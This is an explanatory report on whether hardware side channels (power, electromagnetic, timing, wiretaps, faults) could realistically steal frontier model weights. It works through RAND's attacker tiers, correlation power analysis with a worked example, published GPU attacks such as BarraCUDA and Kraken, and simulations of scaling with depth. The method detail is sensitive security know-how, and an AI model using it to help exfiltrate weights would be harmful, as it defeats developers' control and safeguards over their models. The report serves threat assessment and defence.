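# Whether hardware side channels are a realistic route to stealing frontier model weights

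## What would it take to steal a frontier model through a hardware side channel?

A hardware side channel is an unintended signal from a working chip that reveals something about the data or operations inside. Examples include the chip's power draw, its radio emissions and the time it takes to do a task. Intelligence services and academic researchers have used such signals for decades to recover encryption keys. Chips running neural networks leak in the same way, and researchers have recovered the weights of small networks in laboratories. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is a much harder target because it is enormous and runs across many chips in a guarded building.

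### What the thief gets, and what else the thief needs

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, then multiplies and adds them in a long series of layers. The weights are the fixed numbers it multiplies by. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how wide each one is, and the order of the operations. The weights and architecture together make up the trained model.

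*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organization RAND, singles out the weights because they combine the results of nearly everything expensive about a model, namely the computing time, the training data and the improvements in method. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Stealing the weights would spare a rival from paying for all of that again.

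The developer also can't control how a stolen copy is used. Customers normally reach a frontier model over the internet, so the developer can log their requests, filter the answers and close accounts. It can do none of this when a copy runs on somebody else's machines, and whoever holds the copy can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

According to RAND, the thief needs only two other things. One is hardware to run the model, and RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The other is the model's architecture, which is compact enough for an engineer to memorize and which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights anyway.

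Models with freely released weights show how short this list is. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, explains how to run the model with standard software, using one command to install the program and another to start it. A thief would have to write some of that software for a secret architecture, and would need a cluster of accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. Neither is a serious obstacle to a state or a large company.

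### From the disk to the arithmetic units

Where the weights might leak depends on where they are. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides an AI data center into zones. The two that matter most here are the storage zone, which keeps the data, and the computing zone, which holds servers with accelerators.

The weights are stored as ordinary files. If the operator encrypts them, an attacker who copies the files also needs the key to read them. The processor uses that key to decrypt the files, and its power draw or timing may depend on the key.

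To start the model, a server decrypts the files and loads the weights, usually unencrypted, into host memory, the main memory of its general-purpose processor. Unless the operator uses confidential computing (hardware that keeps data encrypted even while in use), software with high enough privileges can read the weights there, and so can someone who taps the memory modules. The server then sends the weights over a chip link to the accelerators, each of which receives a share because a frontier model is too big for one.

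After loading, the weights mostly stay in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack inside the accelerator's own package, so there is no exposed wire between memory and processor for an attacker to tap. The links between accelerators are more exposed and stay busy. Guo and Tomlinson cite NVLink as an example within a rack and InfiniBand-type networks between racks. In the simulations of *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026), communication took up 89.4% of the average completion time for Kimi K3, the model that Moonshot trained further to make K3.1 Pro. But while a model answers questions, the links carry mainly intermediate results, whose timing and volume may reveal the architecture. An attacker who wants to copy the weights from a link has a better chance while the model is loading.

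The last step is the arithmetic, in which the accelerator fetches weights from HBM into small on-chip memories for each token and multiplies them by the incoming data. Transistors use energy when they switch, and how many switch depends on the numbers involved, so the chip's power draw and the electromagnetic field around it reveal something about the weights. The signal is faint because an accelerator performs thousands of these multiplications at once and an outside sensor picks up their sum.

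Mixture-of-experts models complicate the theft because they use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K3's layers contain 896 blocks of weights, called experts, and the model picks 16 of them per token. TechNode gives about 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion for K3.1 Pro, or roughly 4%. Weights that the chip does not use do not affect its arithmetic, so an attacker who wanted the whole model would need to record for long enough, and over varied enough requests, for every expert to be used. They would need to do this at every accelerator that holds part of the model.

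### Side channels, taps and faults

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys side-channel attacks on neural networks and sorts them by the source of the leak. The categories fall into a few families that differ in what they reveal and how close the attacker must get.

Power and electromagnetic attacks use the imprint just described. The attacker records the signal many times while the chip runs computations, then looks for statistical agreement between these recordings, called traces, and guesses about the weights. This usually requires a probe on or near the hardware. Among side-channel attacks, this family has the best record of recovering the weights themselves. Mohammadi and colleagues describe BarraCUDA, an attack that recovered weights from the electromagnetic emissions of Nvidia chips.

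Timing and contention attacks need no probe. When two programs share a chip, each can delay the other by using its caches and processing time, so an attacker running one program can use its delays to infer what the other is doing. Mohammadi and colleagues report that an attack named Leaky DNN recovered layer dimensions from the delays that arise when a shared GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common accelerator) switches between users. Such attacks mostly reveal the model's architecture. They reveal little about the values of the weights because a multiplication generally takes the same time whatever the numbers are. Hardware that skips multiplications by zero is an exception, since the time saved depends on the data. An outsider also can't share a chip with the model if the developer keeps whole servers for itself.

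Residual data is data left in memory after its owner has finished with it. A program may receive a block of memory that still holds another program's data. RAND also describes the cold boot attack, in which an attacker chills memory chips with liquid nitrogen so that their contents survive a restart, then reads them with special software. Residual data is a borderline type of side channel because the attacker gets the data itself without having to infer it.

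Unlike all of these, a tap on a wire records the traffic directly. An interposer, for example, is a device inserted between a chip or memory module and its socket. RAND treats wiretaps as a separate kind of attack and mentions capturing weights in transit as one use. A tap can copy data at the full speed of the wire, so the size of the model is hardly an obstacle. Encryption on the wire is an obstacle, as is the need to open a server and install the tap.

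Fault attacks change data instead of reading it. The attacker disturbs the chip's clock or voltage, fires a laser at a transistor, or uses Rowhammer, a technique in which repeated access to some rows of memory flips bits in neighboring rows. RAND lists one form of fault analysis among side channels, and Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish active side-channel attacks, which disturb the system, from passive ones, which only observe it. Separating fault attacks from attacks that read data is useful because they do different damage. Reading the weights exposes them to unauthorized people, which is a breach of confidentiality, while altering them means they are no longer what the developer made, which is a breach of integrity. A fault can still help a thief, because a glitch that makes a processor skip a security check may give access to a protected file.

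### How much there is to steal

A trillion weights at one byte each come to 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

We can't be sure how close that is to a real frontier model, because the leading American labs rarely publish parameter counts. Kimi K3.1 Pro is one model whose size is known. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, a common format, 2.8 terabytes at one byte, and still 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte.

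Only estimates are available for the sizes of closed models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) infers a model's effective size from how much factual knowledge it has, using 93 open models to calibrate the relation. It estimates about 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 3.5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 3.0 trillion for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 3.2 either way, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a range of 943 billion to 9.6 trillion. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses how much well-known text a model has memorized. Its figures, including 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6 and 217 billion for OpenAI's gpt-5.3-chat, are only lower bounds, so they don't contradict the larger estimates. One trillion parameters is a reasonable round number, though probably low for the largest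 models.

Side-channel attacks have traditionally targeted encryption keys, which are far smaller. A strong modern key has 256 bits, so 8 trillion bits is as much data as 31 billion keys. An attacker who extracts one correct bit per second has the key in under five minutes. To take 8 trillion bits within a year, the attacker needs about 250,000 correct bits every second. Storing the weights in half a byte each would halve that rate, to about 125,000 bits per second.

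Given this arithmetic, the difficulty depends on how much of the model the attacker wants. RAND reports that many consider reading all the weights through a side channel infeasible, given the size of the weights and the low throughput of side channels. Reading a useful part would be less work. *Kraken* (2026), which presents electromagnetic attacks on neural networks, acknowledges that billions or trillions of weights make extraction hard, but argues that in many practical settings an adversary needs only a subset. That leaves open whether any subset of a frontier model would be worth having.

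The remaining option is to steal a secret that unlocks the weights, such as the decryption key or the credentials of someone with access. RAND regards this as an effective use of side channels, for reasons clear from the numbers above. But a thief with the key still needs the encrypted files, and must move terabytes out of the data center by some ordinary route. RAND assumes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent.

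### Which attackers, and what counts as realistic

An attack that is hopeless for a lone hacker may be routine for an intelligence agency, so RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. The table condenses the definitions as reproduced in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
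|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited security expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking tools, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have access but fewer resources |
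| OC4, standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public research | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

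The two highest categories, OC4 and OC5, differ partly in frequency. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful of operations that such a state cares about most.

A side-channel attack that has worked in a lab is realistic only if a particular attacker in this table could carry it out with the access they can get, whether that is an account on a shared server, a receiver outside the fence or a probe on the chip. The attacker also needs enough time and money to make the recordings and analyze them. The risk of detection matters too. A receiver in a parked van may go unnoticed for months, while a server that someone has opened up may be discovered before the next inspection.

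RAND built similar conditions into its feasibility scores, which run from 1 to 5. Each score is the rough likelihood that a single operation succeeds, based on whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the cost and risk. RAND counts an attack as a success if it directly helps toward stealing the weights, even as one step among several, so a high score for side channels does not imply that anyone could read out a whole model. RAND also assumes the target is an average technology company with basic defenses, and a frontier lab's data center should be better defended than that.

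RAND interviewed 32 experts, and side channels were among the attacks they disagreed about most. Their views also diverged more about OC4 and OC5 attackers, who are the most likely to try something this difficult, than about weaker ones. Public evidence does little to resolve this disagreement. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Cost estimates can also mislead, because a state that already owns the equipment and employs the specialists pays only the added cost of another operation.

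The last condition is that the attacker has no easier way to get the same weights. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking model weights, including side channels, bribery, stolen passwords and unpatched software. An attacker who could place a probe beside an accelerator has no reason to do so if paying an engineer to copy the files would be easier. In that case, the side-channel attack is feasible but not realistic.

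## How are weights recovered from power and electromagnetic measurements?

Most attacks that recover weights from a chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions use correlation power analysis, which cryptographers introduced in 2004 to recover encryption keys. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how the signal would vary between runs if the guess were right, and checks the prediction against recordings of many runs. The same calculation applied to electromagnetic signals is often called correlation electromagnetic analysis.

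### Guessing one weight at a time

The method works because a chip computes in small steps. It can't add up all the products behind one of a layer's outputs at once, so it keeps a running total in a register, a tiny store inside the processor. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, write each step as:

*new partial sum = weight × input + old partial sum*

The first partial sum is zero, and each later one includes one more weight. An attacker who knows the inputs and has already recovered the earlier weights can calculate the old partial sum, so the next weight is the only unknown.

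To find a weight, the attacker runs the network on many known inputs and records a trace of each run. For each value the weight could have, they then calculate what the partial sum would have been in each run once that weight's contribution was added. This is quick for an 8-bit integer weight, which has only 256 possible values. Guessing whole sets of weights together would be infeasible, because each added weight multiplies the number of combinations by 256.

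The attacker now has a list of numbers for each candidate and needs a rule, called a leakage model, to turn them into predictions about a physical signal. Two leakage models are standard. The Hamming weight model assumes the signal rises with the number of ones in a value's binary form. It suits a chip that resets its internal wires to zero before sending a value over them. The Hamming distance model counts the bits that change when a new value overwrites an old one. It suits registers, where a bit that stays the same causes little switching.

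Both models predict only which runs should produce a stronger signal than others, not the voltage itself. This is enough because the attacker compares predictions with measurements using the correlation coefficient, which ignores scale. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two series rise and fall together. The attacker calculates it for every candidate, keeps the candidate with the highest coefficient, and uses that candidate to compute the partial sum for the next weight. Once a whole layer is known, the attacker can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer.

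### A worked example

Suppose a weight must be 1, 2 or 3, and the attacker knows that the register holds 5 before the multiplication. They run the chip with inputs from 1 to 5 and measure the signal each time. If the weight is 2, an input of 3 adds 6 to the register, taking it from 5 to 11. In binary, 0101 becomes 1011, so three bits flip. The table gives the same calculation for every combination of weight and input, with invented signal strengths in arbitrary units.

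| Input | Measured signal | Bits changed if weight is 1 | Bits changed if weight is 2 | Bits changed if weight is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2 (5 to 6) | 1 (5 to 7) | 3 (5 to 8) |
| 2 | 21 | 1 (5 to 7) | 2 (5 to 9) | 3 (5 to 11) |
| 3 | 24 | 3 (5 to 8) | 3 (5 to 11) | 3 (5 to 14) |
| 4 | 16 | 2 (5 to 9) | 1 (5 to 13) | 2 (5 to 17) |
| 5 | 20 | 4 (5 to 10) | 2 (5 to 15) | 2 (5 to 20) |
| Correlation with signal | | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.23 |

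To calculate the correlation for a candidate weight of 2, the attacker subtracts each series' average from its values. The average is 1.8 for the predictions and 19 for the measurements. Multiplying the paired differences and adding the products gives 13. The squared differences add up to 2.8 for the predictions and 64 for the measurements, so the correlation is 13 divided by the square root of 2.8 × 64, which is 0.97. The other two candidates have much lower correlations, so the weight is 2.

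Five traces are enough here only because the invented signal has almost no noise. On a real chip, one register's bit flips make up a tiny part of what the probe picks up. With *n* traces, a wrong guess will typically show a correlation of around 1/√*n* by chance. If the right guess has a true correlation of 0.005, the attacker needs about a million traces before that correlation is five times the chance level. Halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces needed. The trace counts in published attacks therefore largely reflect how weak the signal is relative to the noise.

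The starting value of the register also matters. If it had been 0, the attacker could not have told a weight of 1 from a weight of 2, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits one place left without changing the number of ones. *Kraken* warns that correlation may be unreliable for the first weight in a sum and recommends attacking the first two weights together.

### The first attacks, on microcontrollers

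*CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018), better known as CSI NN after the title of its 2019 version, brought the method to neural networks. The researchers targeted an 8-bit Atmel ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, both microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors in household devices. They cut open the chip's package and held an electromagnetic probe close to the silicon.

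The networks used 32-bit floating-point weights, which are stored as a sign, an exponent and significant digits. There are over four billion possible 32-bit patterns, but the 8-bit chip handled each number one byte at a time, so the researchers could attack the bytes separately. They also limited the search to weights between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01. In the experiments they plotted, 1,000 traces were enough to make the right candidate stand out.

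One attack recovered a weight of 0.89 as 0.890625. A network still works with an error that small, but an encryption key would be useless. Batina and colleagues concluded that weights can be easier to attack than keys in this respect.

The researchers recovered the architecture from the same kind of recording. After adding up its products, each neuron (one unit in a layer) applies a fixed formula called an activation function, and different functions take different amounts of time. On average, the chip needed about 6 microseconds for ReLU and 189 for the sigmoid, two common choices. The researchers could also count the neurons in the trace, because multiplications and activation functions leave visibly different patterns. They then recovered the weights layer by layer.

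These were very favorable conditions. A microcontroller does one multiplication at a time, and the deepest network whose trace Batina and colleagues displayed had three hidden layers with six, five and five neurons. They argued that the effort would grow only in proportion to the size of the network, but they had no large network to test this on.

Other researchers later attacked FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rearrange. Mohammadi and colleagues describe one later attack, NNLeak, as extracting complete networks through power analysis. Qaiss and colleagues, however, know of no attack on an edge device (a device used outside a data center, such as a camera or drone) that has recovered every layer of a trained model with realistic depth and complexity. Both claims can be true if the networks NNLeak extracted were simple.

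### Moving to GPUs

A GPU is a much noisier target because it runs many threads, or streams of instructions, at the same time and not always in the same order. Researchers had used physical signals to work out the architectures of networks on GPUs, but not the weights. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were, to their knowledge, the first to recover the weights as well, in *BarraCUDA*. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

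The researchers attacked two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, which manufacturers build into robots, cameras and drones. The attack assumes that the thief has the device, can open it, and knows the network's architecture. The researchers removed the heatsinks and cooled the chips with a fan. On the Nano, they placed the probe between two capacitors in the power circuit. The surface of the chip also leaked, but the capacitors were easier to find and use. The Orin Nano leaked near its capacitors too, but getting a usable signal from its chip required a probe for higher frequencies. An oscilloscope recorded ten billion samples per second, and the leak disappeared when the rate fell below about five billion.

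Much of the work took place before the attack itself, on a second board that the attacker controls. The researchers disassembled the machine code generated by TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running networks quickly, to learn the order in which the GPU added up the products. To find when each weight affected the signal, they used a leakage test that was also used in the far-field experiments discussed later. The test compares traces recorded with a weight held at one value against traces in which the same weight takes random values. At each moment, it divides the difference between the two average signals by the standard error of that difference. If the result is above 4.5 or below −4.5, the weight probably affects the signal at that moment.

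An attacker can use this test to find where to put the probe and which few samples to analyze, out of as many as 400,000 per trace. The test can't recover a secret weight, because the person running it has to be able to change the weight.

Horvath and colleagues attacked EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of parameters. Its convolutional layers slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. On the Jetson Nano, the weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, with about 35,000 possible values between −5 and 5. Recording the traces took ten days. Aligning them took another one to two days, because the GPU's clock isn't perfectly steady and the same operation falls at slightly different points in different traces. Some weights needed as many as 20 million traces. The researchers reported recovering 9,564 parameters from the first two convolutional layers.

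Recovering each weight took about six minutes of computation once the traces were lined up. At that rate, recovering 9,564 parameters one after another would take about 40 days, though an attacker could split the work among many computers without recording the traces again.

The attack on the Orin Nano, which used 8-bit integer weights, was faster, with one day of recording and one of alignment. Recovering a weight took 300,000 traces on average and up to 3 million for the hardest. The researchers recovered 316 parameters, all from the first layer. They stopped there because the GPU has an instruction that multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the results in a single step. In later layers, each sum an attacker can observe therefore depends on four unknown weights, with about 4.3 billion possible combinations. In the first layer, the images had only one channel, so each sum depended on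 a single unknown weight.

An attacker who can choose the inputs can get around this by setting three of the four to zero, which removes three of the weights from the sum. Horvath and colleagues did this on a separate fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives all 784 inputs, and again needed about 300,000 traces on average. But an attacker directly controls only the inputs to the first layer. To get zeros deeper in the network, they would have to calculate inputs that produce them, or record many more traces and keep the ones where zeros occur by chance. Horvath and colleagues proposed both methods and left open whether the first would work in practice.

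Processing several requests together as a batch, as servers often do, made recovery only somewhat harder on the Orin Nano. The number of traces needed rose from about 300,000 for one image at a time to 500,000 for batches of 16. A small GPU can run only so many threads at once, so a bigger batch mostly makes the run longer.

The two layers recovered on the Nano came from a real network architecture, but their weights were random rather than trained. According to Qaiss and colleagues, who checked with the BarraCUDA team, the values were spread evenly between −5 and 5. The method also relies on knowing the previous partial sum, so an error in one weight carries into everything calculated from it. Horvath and colleagues expected deeper layers to need no more traces than the first ones, but Qaiss and colleagues later found in simulations that the number grows steeply with depth.

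Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised its customers to prevent physical access to the boards.

### Getting more out of each trace

BarraCUDA attacked networks running on the GPU's general-purpose cores. Large language models do most of their arithmetic on Tensor Cores, separate units that multiply blocks of numbers with one instruction. *Kraken*, published in March 2026 by largely the same team, was the first attack to recover weights from a network running on Tensor Cores. The researchers used the Jetson Orin Nano again, with the GPU clock at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz.

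The test network had only two layers, each with 32 kernels of nine 8-bit weights, for a total of 288 weights in the first layer. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so the researchers photographed the circuits through the exposed back of the chip and used the image to decide where to hold the probe. They recovered all 288 first-layer weights. As before, each visible sum depended on four weights, and they set three of the four inputs to zero. They expected an attack without this control over the inputs to need more traces.

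The main advance was a better leakage model. An Nvidia GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose threads normally carry out the same instruction at the same time. In this network, one Tensor Core instruction combined each weight with 16 different inputs and so changed 16 registers that all depended on that weight. BarraCUDA's model predicted the bit changes in one thread's register and treated the rest as noise. The warp-level model adds up the predicted changes in all 16:

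*predicted signal = bits changed in register 1 + bits changed in register 2 + … + bits changed in register 16*

In the ideal case, where the 16 changes are independent and equally strong, this quadruples the correlation and cuts the number of traces needed by a factor of 16.

The size of the improvement over BarraCUDA is unclear. The paper reports average trace counts of both 300,000 and 100,000, and contrasts them with the millions that BarraCUDA needed. But BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights on the same board was 300,000, and 3 million was its maximum. The average therefore fell by at most a factor of three, and possibly not at all. The result is still progress, because the Tensor Cores do more work in parallel and the clock was faster.

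The researchers also exploited the fact that a network uses the same weight many times in one run. As a kernel slides across the image, each of its weights is applied to a different part of the image at each moment, and a little information leaks each time. A higher-order attack combines these leaks. For two moments, the attacker adds the two predicted signals, squares the sum of the two measured samples, and correlates the results. Cryptographers developed such attacks to defeat masking, a defense that hides a key behind random numbers, but the researchers used them to reduce the number of traces needed.

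With three moments combined, the correct value for one weight ranked first after just over 10,000 traces. This was one of the best examples, not an average. Finding a good spot for the probe still mattered more than the number of moments.

The attack doesn't carry over directly to language models. A language model first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. An attacker can choose the tokens but not the individual numbers, so they can't set three inputs out of four to zero. According to *Kraken*, they would instead have to target the separate multiplications inside the Tensor Cores. The researchers had not worked out exactly how those units compute partial sums.

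### Measuring from a meter away

All of these attacks worked in the near field, with a probe right at the chip. *Kraken* also includes the first published test of whether a language model's weights leak into the far field, through radio waves that have traveled away from the hardware. A common formula puts the boundary between the two at 2*D*²/λ, where *D* is the width of the radiating source and λ is the wavelength. *Kraken* treats the 2.5 cm wide chip as the source and uses a wavelength of about 12 cm, which gives a boundary of roughly 1 cm. It cautions that other parts of the card may be the source instead, which would change the boundary.

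The researchers targeted an unmodified Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta language model with about a billion weights. They pointed an antenna at the card and tuned a software-controlled radio receiver to 2,565 MHz, the GPU's clock frequency. The clock signal acts like the carrier wave of an AM radio station, and the computation makes it slightly stronger or weaker. Because they only had to record a narrow band, they didn't need an extremely fast oscilloscope.

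The researchers first ran fixed-versus-random leakage tests and, with 300,000 traces, found a statistical difference between runs in which a single first-layer weight stayed fixed and runs in which it varied. One of these tests used a batch of 128 copies of the same input and placed the antenna 25 cm away with no glass in between. The researchers could also count the model's generated tokens by looking at the trace. Neither result gives the value of a weight, and the leakage test only establishes that the weight influences the signal.

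In the much narrower recovery test, the researchers tried to recover one weight from each of three matrices in the model's attention mechanism, the part that relates each token to the others. Each visible sum depended on eight weights. The researchers assumed they already knew the first seven and searched for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. They estimated that without this knowledge, an attacker would face a search of up to 44 bits for every weight. They collected 2 million traces by running 4,000 different inputs 500 times each, and averaged the repeats to reduce the noise.

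With 2 million traces recorded from 100 cm away through a pane of glass, the attack ranked the correct values of three weights first, fifth and twelfth among the candidates. Random guessing would rank a correct value around 2,550th on average, so the signal carried information about the weights. But an attacker who always picked the top candidate would have gotten only one of the three weights right, without knowing which one. Results were better at 25 cm without the glass, even with only 1 million traces.

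*Kraken* considers an attack on a model that a developer built by adding a small set of weights, trained for a particular purpose, to a free base model. The attacker already knows the base model and needs to recover only the added weights. With a fully proprietary model, the attacker would have to recover all the weights. Even for the smaller theft, *Kraken* concludes that exploiting the far-field leak is not yet practical and that metal shielding would stop it.

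### The record so far

Some electromagnetic attacks recover a network's weights without using correlation. Qaiss and colleagues mention one from 2026 that uses the signal only to tell whether individual neurons are switched on, then works out the weights mathematically. Other attacks try to recover the data instead. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues measured a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a version of Llama 3.2 1B. With a probe under the circuit board, they identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 sensitive words the model was producing. A second version of the attack could rank all of the roughly 128,000 tokens the model knows, but it used the model's weights, which are public in this case but would be unavailable to someone trying to steal them.

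No one appears to have published a recovery of weights from a data center accelerator, such as Nvidia's A100 or H100, through power or electromagnetic measurements, though a state agency might have done it in secret. The closest public result is from the *Kraken* experiments, which used a gaming card. When Qaiss and colleagues reviewed earlier weight-extraction attacks in November 2026, the only two they cited on GPUs were *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*. For larger GPUs, Horvath and colleagues suggested covering the chip with several probes that record in parallel, but they didn't try it.

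| Attack | Target | Access | Traces | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Small networks on two microcontrollers | Probe on an opened chip | 1,000 in each weight experiment plotted | Architecture and weights, with small rounding errors |
| Horvath and colleagues | EfficientNet-B0 with random weights, Jetson Nano | Heatsink removed, probe beside the chip | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters from two layers |
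| Horvath and colleagues | EfficientNet-B0, Jetson Orin Nano | Heatsink removed, probe beside the chip | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | 316 parameters from one layer |
| *Kraken*, near field | Two-layer network on Tensor Cores, Jetson Orin Nano | Probe at the exposed chip, chosen inputs | 100,000 to 300,000 on average, about 10,000 in one of the best cases | All 288 weights of the first layer |
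| *Kraken*, far field | Llama 3.2 1B, RTX 4090 | Antenna 100 cm away, behind glass | 2 million | One weight exactly and two near the top of the list, with seven neighboring weights already known |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, Raspberry Pi 5 | Probe under the circuit board | 120,750 for the 50-word test | Words the model produced and the gist of prompts, but no weights |

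## Do these attacks scale to frontier models, and would part of a model be enough?

BarraCUDA, the attack on small Nvidia computers, recovered 9,564 weights, or about one hundred-millionth of a trillion-weight model. Whether the same method could recover the rest of such a model's weights depends mostly on the deeper layers, which physical experiments have hardly tested. In November 2026, Qaiss and colleagues simulated the attack on complete, trained networks to study those layers.

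### Why a network is harder to read than a cipher

The simulation gave the attacker perfect measurements. The researchers ran each network on thousands of images, calculated every partial sum, and gave the attacker the exact number of bits each one changed in its register. The attacker also knew the architecture and the images, but had to rely on their own earlier results to recover later weights. With no interference or misaligned traces, any failure had to come from the network's own arithmetic.

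Under these conditions, an attacker needs fewer than ten traces to recover the full key of AES, the standard cipher. But with 150,000 traces, the attacker still got some weights wrong in the researchers' main network, an image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights.

One reason is rounding, because the simulated network used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about three significant decimal digits. Suppose a chip keeps exactly three digits, its running total is 512, the next input is 2, and the attacker is choosing between weights of 1.23 and 1.24. The new total is either 514.46 or 514.48, and the chip stores 514 in both cases. The register changes in the same way for both weights, so this trace can't help the attacker choose. With a running total of 5.12, the results would be 7.58 and 7.60, which the attacker could tell apart.

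Running totals tend to grow as the chip adds more products, so the problem gets worse later in each sum. Qaiss and colleagues compared each weight with its closest neighbor in the number format. The two gave the same result for roughly a quarter of the images at the start of a sum, half by the second weight, and nearly all late in a long sum. Extra traces help only if they include an image for which the candidates give different results.

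The data also vary less in deeper layers, because an image classifier discards detail until only a label is left, whereas a cipher makes its output look random. The lower variation makes weights harder to recover by correlation. In the extreme case, a weight's input is zero for every image, so the weight never affects the register. The attacker can't recover that weight, but a copy of the model works without it.

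Earlier researchers often used random inputs and random weights, both of which were misleading. Random inputs caused more errors than real images in nearly every layer. In networks with random weights, the values either overflowed the number format or shrank toward zero, and by the fourth or fifth layer the attacker got every weight wrong. BarraCUDA used random weights, so its results are a poor guide to how the attack would do on a deep, trained network.

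### Depth and noise

A thief doesn't need to recover every bit of the weights correctly, so the table gives the number of noise-free traces needed for a copy that classifies images about as accurately as the original. For AES, it gives the number needed to recover the exact key.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 (the first round) | 16 key bytes | Under 10 |
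| Small image classifier | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

The number of traces an attack needs seems to depend little on the number of weights and much more on depth. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are nearly the same size, but ResNet-18 needs at least ten times as many traces. Within VGG-11, the attacker needed 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. With ResNet-18, the attack still failed in the second-to-last layer after 200,000 traces. That run took about 2,400 GPU-hours, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

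In these results, the attacker already takes advantage of the fact that a convolutional network reuses each weight across the image, and picks the place where the inputs vary most. Without this improvement, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

If the number of traces needed kept doubling with every layer or two, nobody could record enough for a model with 96 layers, like GPT-3. But this trend comes from three small convolutional networks, and Qaiss and colleagues didn't test transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They think their techniques are unlikely to scale to models that large, which is reasonable but untested.

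Transformers may behave differently. When *Kraken* ran Llama 3.2 1B on a gaming card, the chip multiplied 16-bit numbers but added the products in 32 bits. A 32-bit total has room for the exact product of two such numbers, so rounding would hide a weight only if the running total were tens of thousands of times larger than the product. The rounding problem may therefore be much milder in language models than in the simulation. The loss of variety may also be milder, since a language model chooses among a hundred thousand or more tokens rather than ten labels. But many transformers are several times deeper than ResNet-18.

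A real attacker also faces unavoidable noise. The researchers added random noise to the simulated measurements and reproduced BarraCUDA's results when its standard deviation was 850 times the signal from a single flipped bit. This fits the rule of thumb from the previous section. The number of flipped bits in a 16-bit register typically varies by about two, so the correlation would be around 2/850, or 0.0024. Distinguishing that from chance takes about 4.5 million traces.

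The researchers then simulated an attack on a trained EfficientNet-B0, using realistic images and this level of noise. With 12.24 million traces, the attacker got 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly right (about 293 of 864) and 1.74% of the second layer's (about 5 of 288). In the calibration run, which used random weights and supplied the correct earlier values at every step, the attacker got 85.76% and 76.39% right. Bitwise accuracy is a strict measure, since it counts a weight as wrong even if only its last digit is off. Still, the attack almost completely failed on the second layer, and the researchers expect full extraction to fail even at much lower noise.

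With noise of just 16 bit flips, about 800,000 traces weren't enough for a working copy of the eight-layer classifier. BarraCUDA's noise is 53 times as strong, and the number of traces needed should grow with the square of the noise, so a rough estimate is more than 2 billion traces. At two million a day, roughly the pace on the Jetson Nano, recording them would take over three years. In the ideal case, Kraken's better leakage model would cut this by a factor of 16, to about ten weeks. So measurement advances could put a small, eight-layer network within reach.

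### What grows with the size of the model

One trace covers many weights. Each time a model processes a token, it uses all or a large share of its weights, and a recording of the whole computation contains a little information about each weight used. In the simulation, the same 5,000 traces were used for all 550,000 weights. So although a single weight might need 100,000 traces, an attacker would not need 10¹⁷ traces for a trillion weights.

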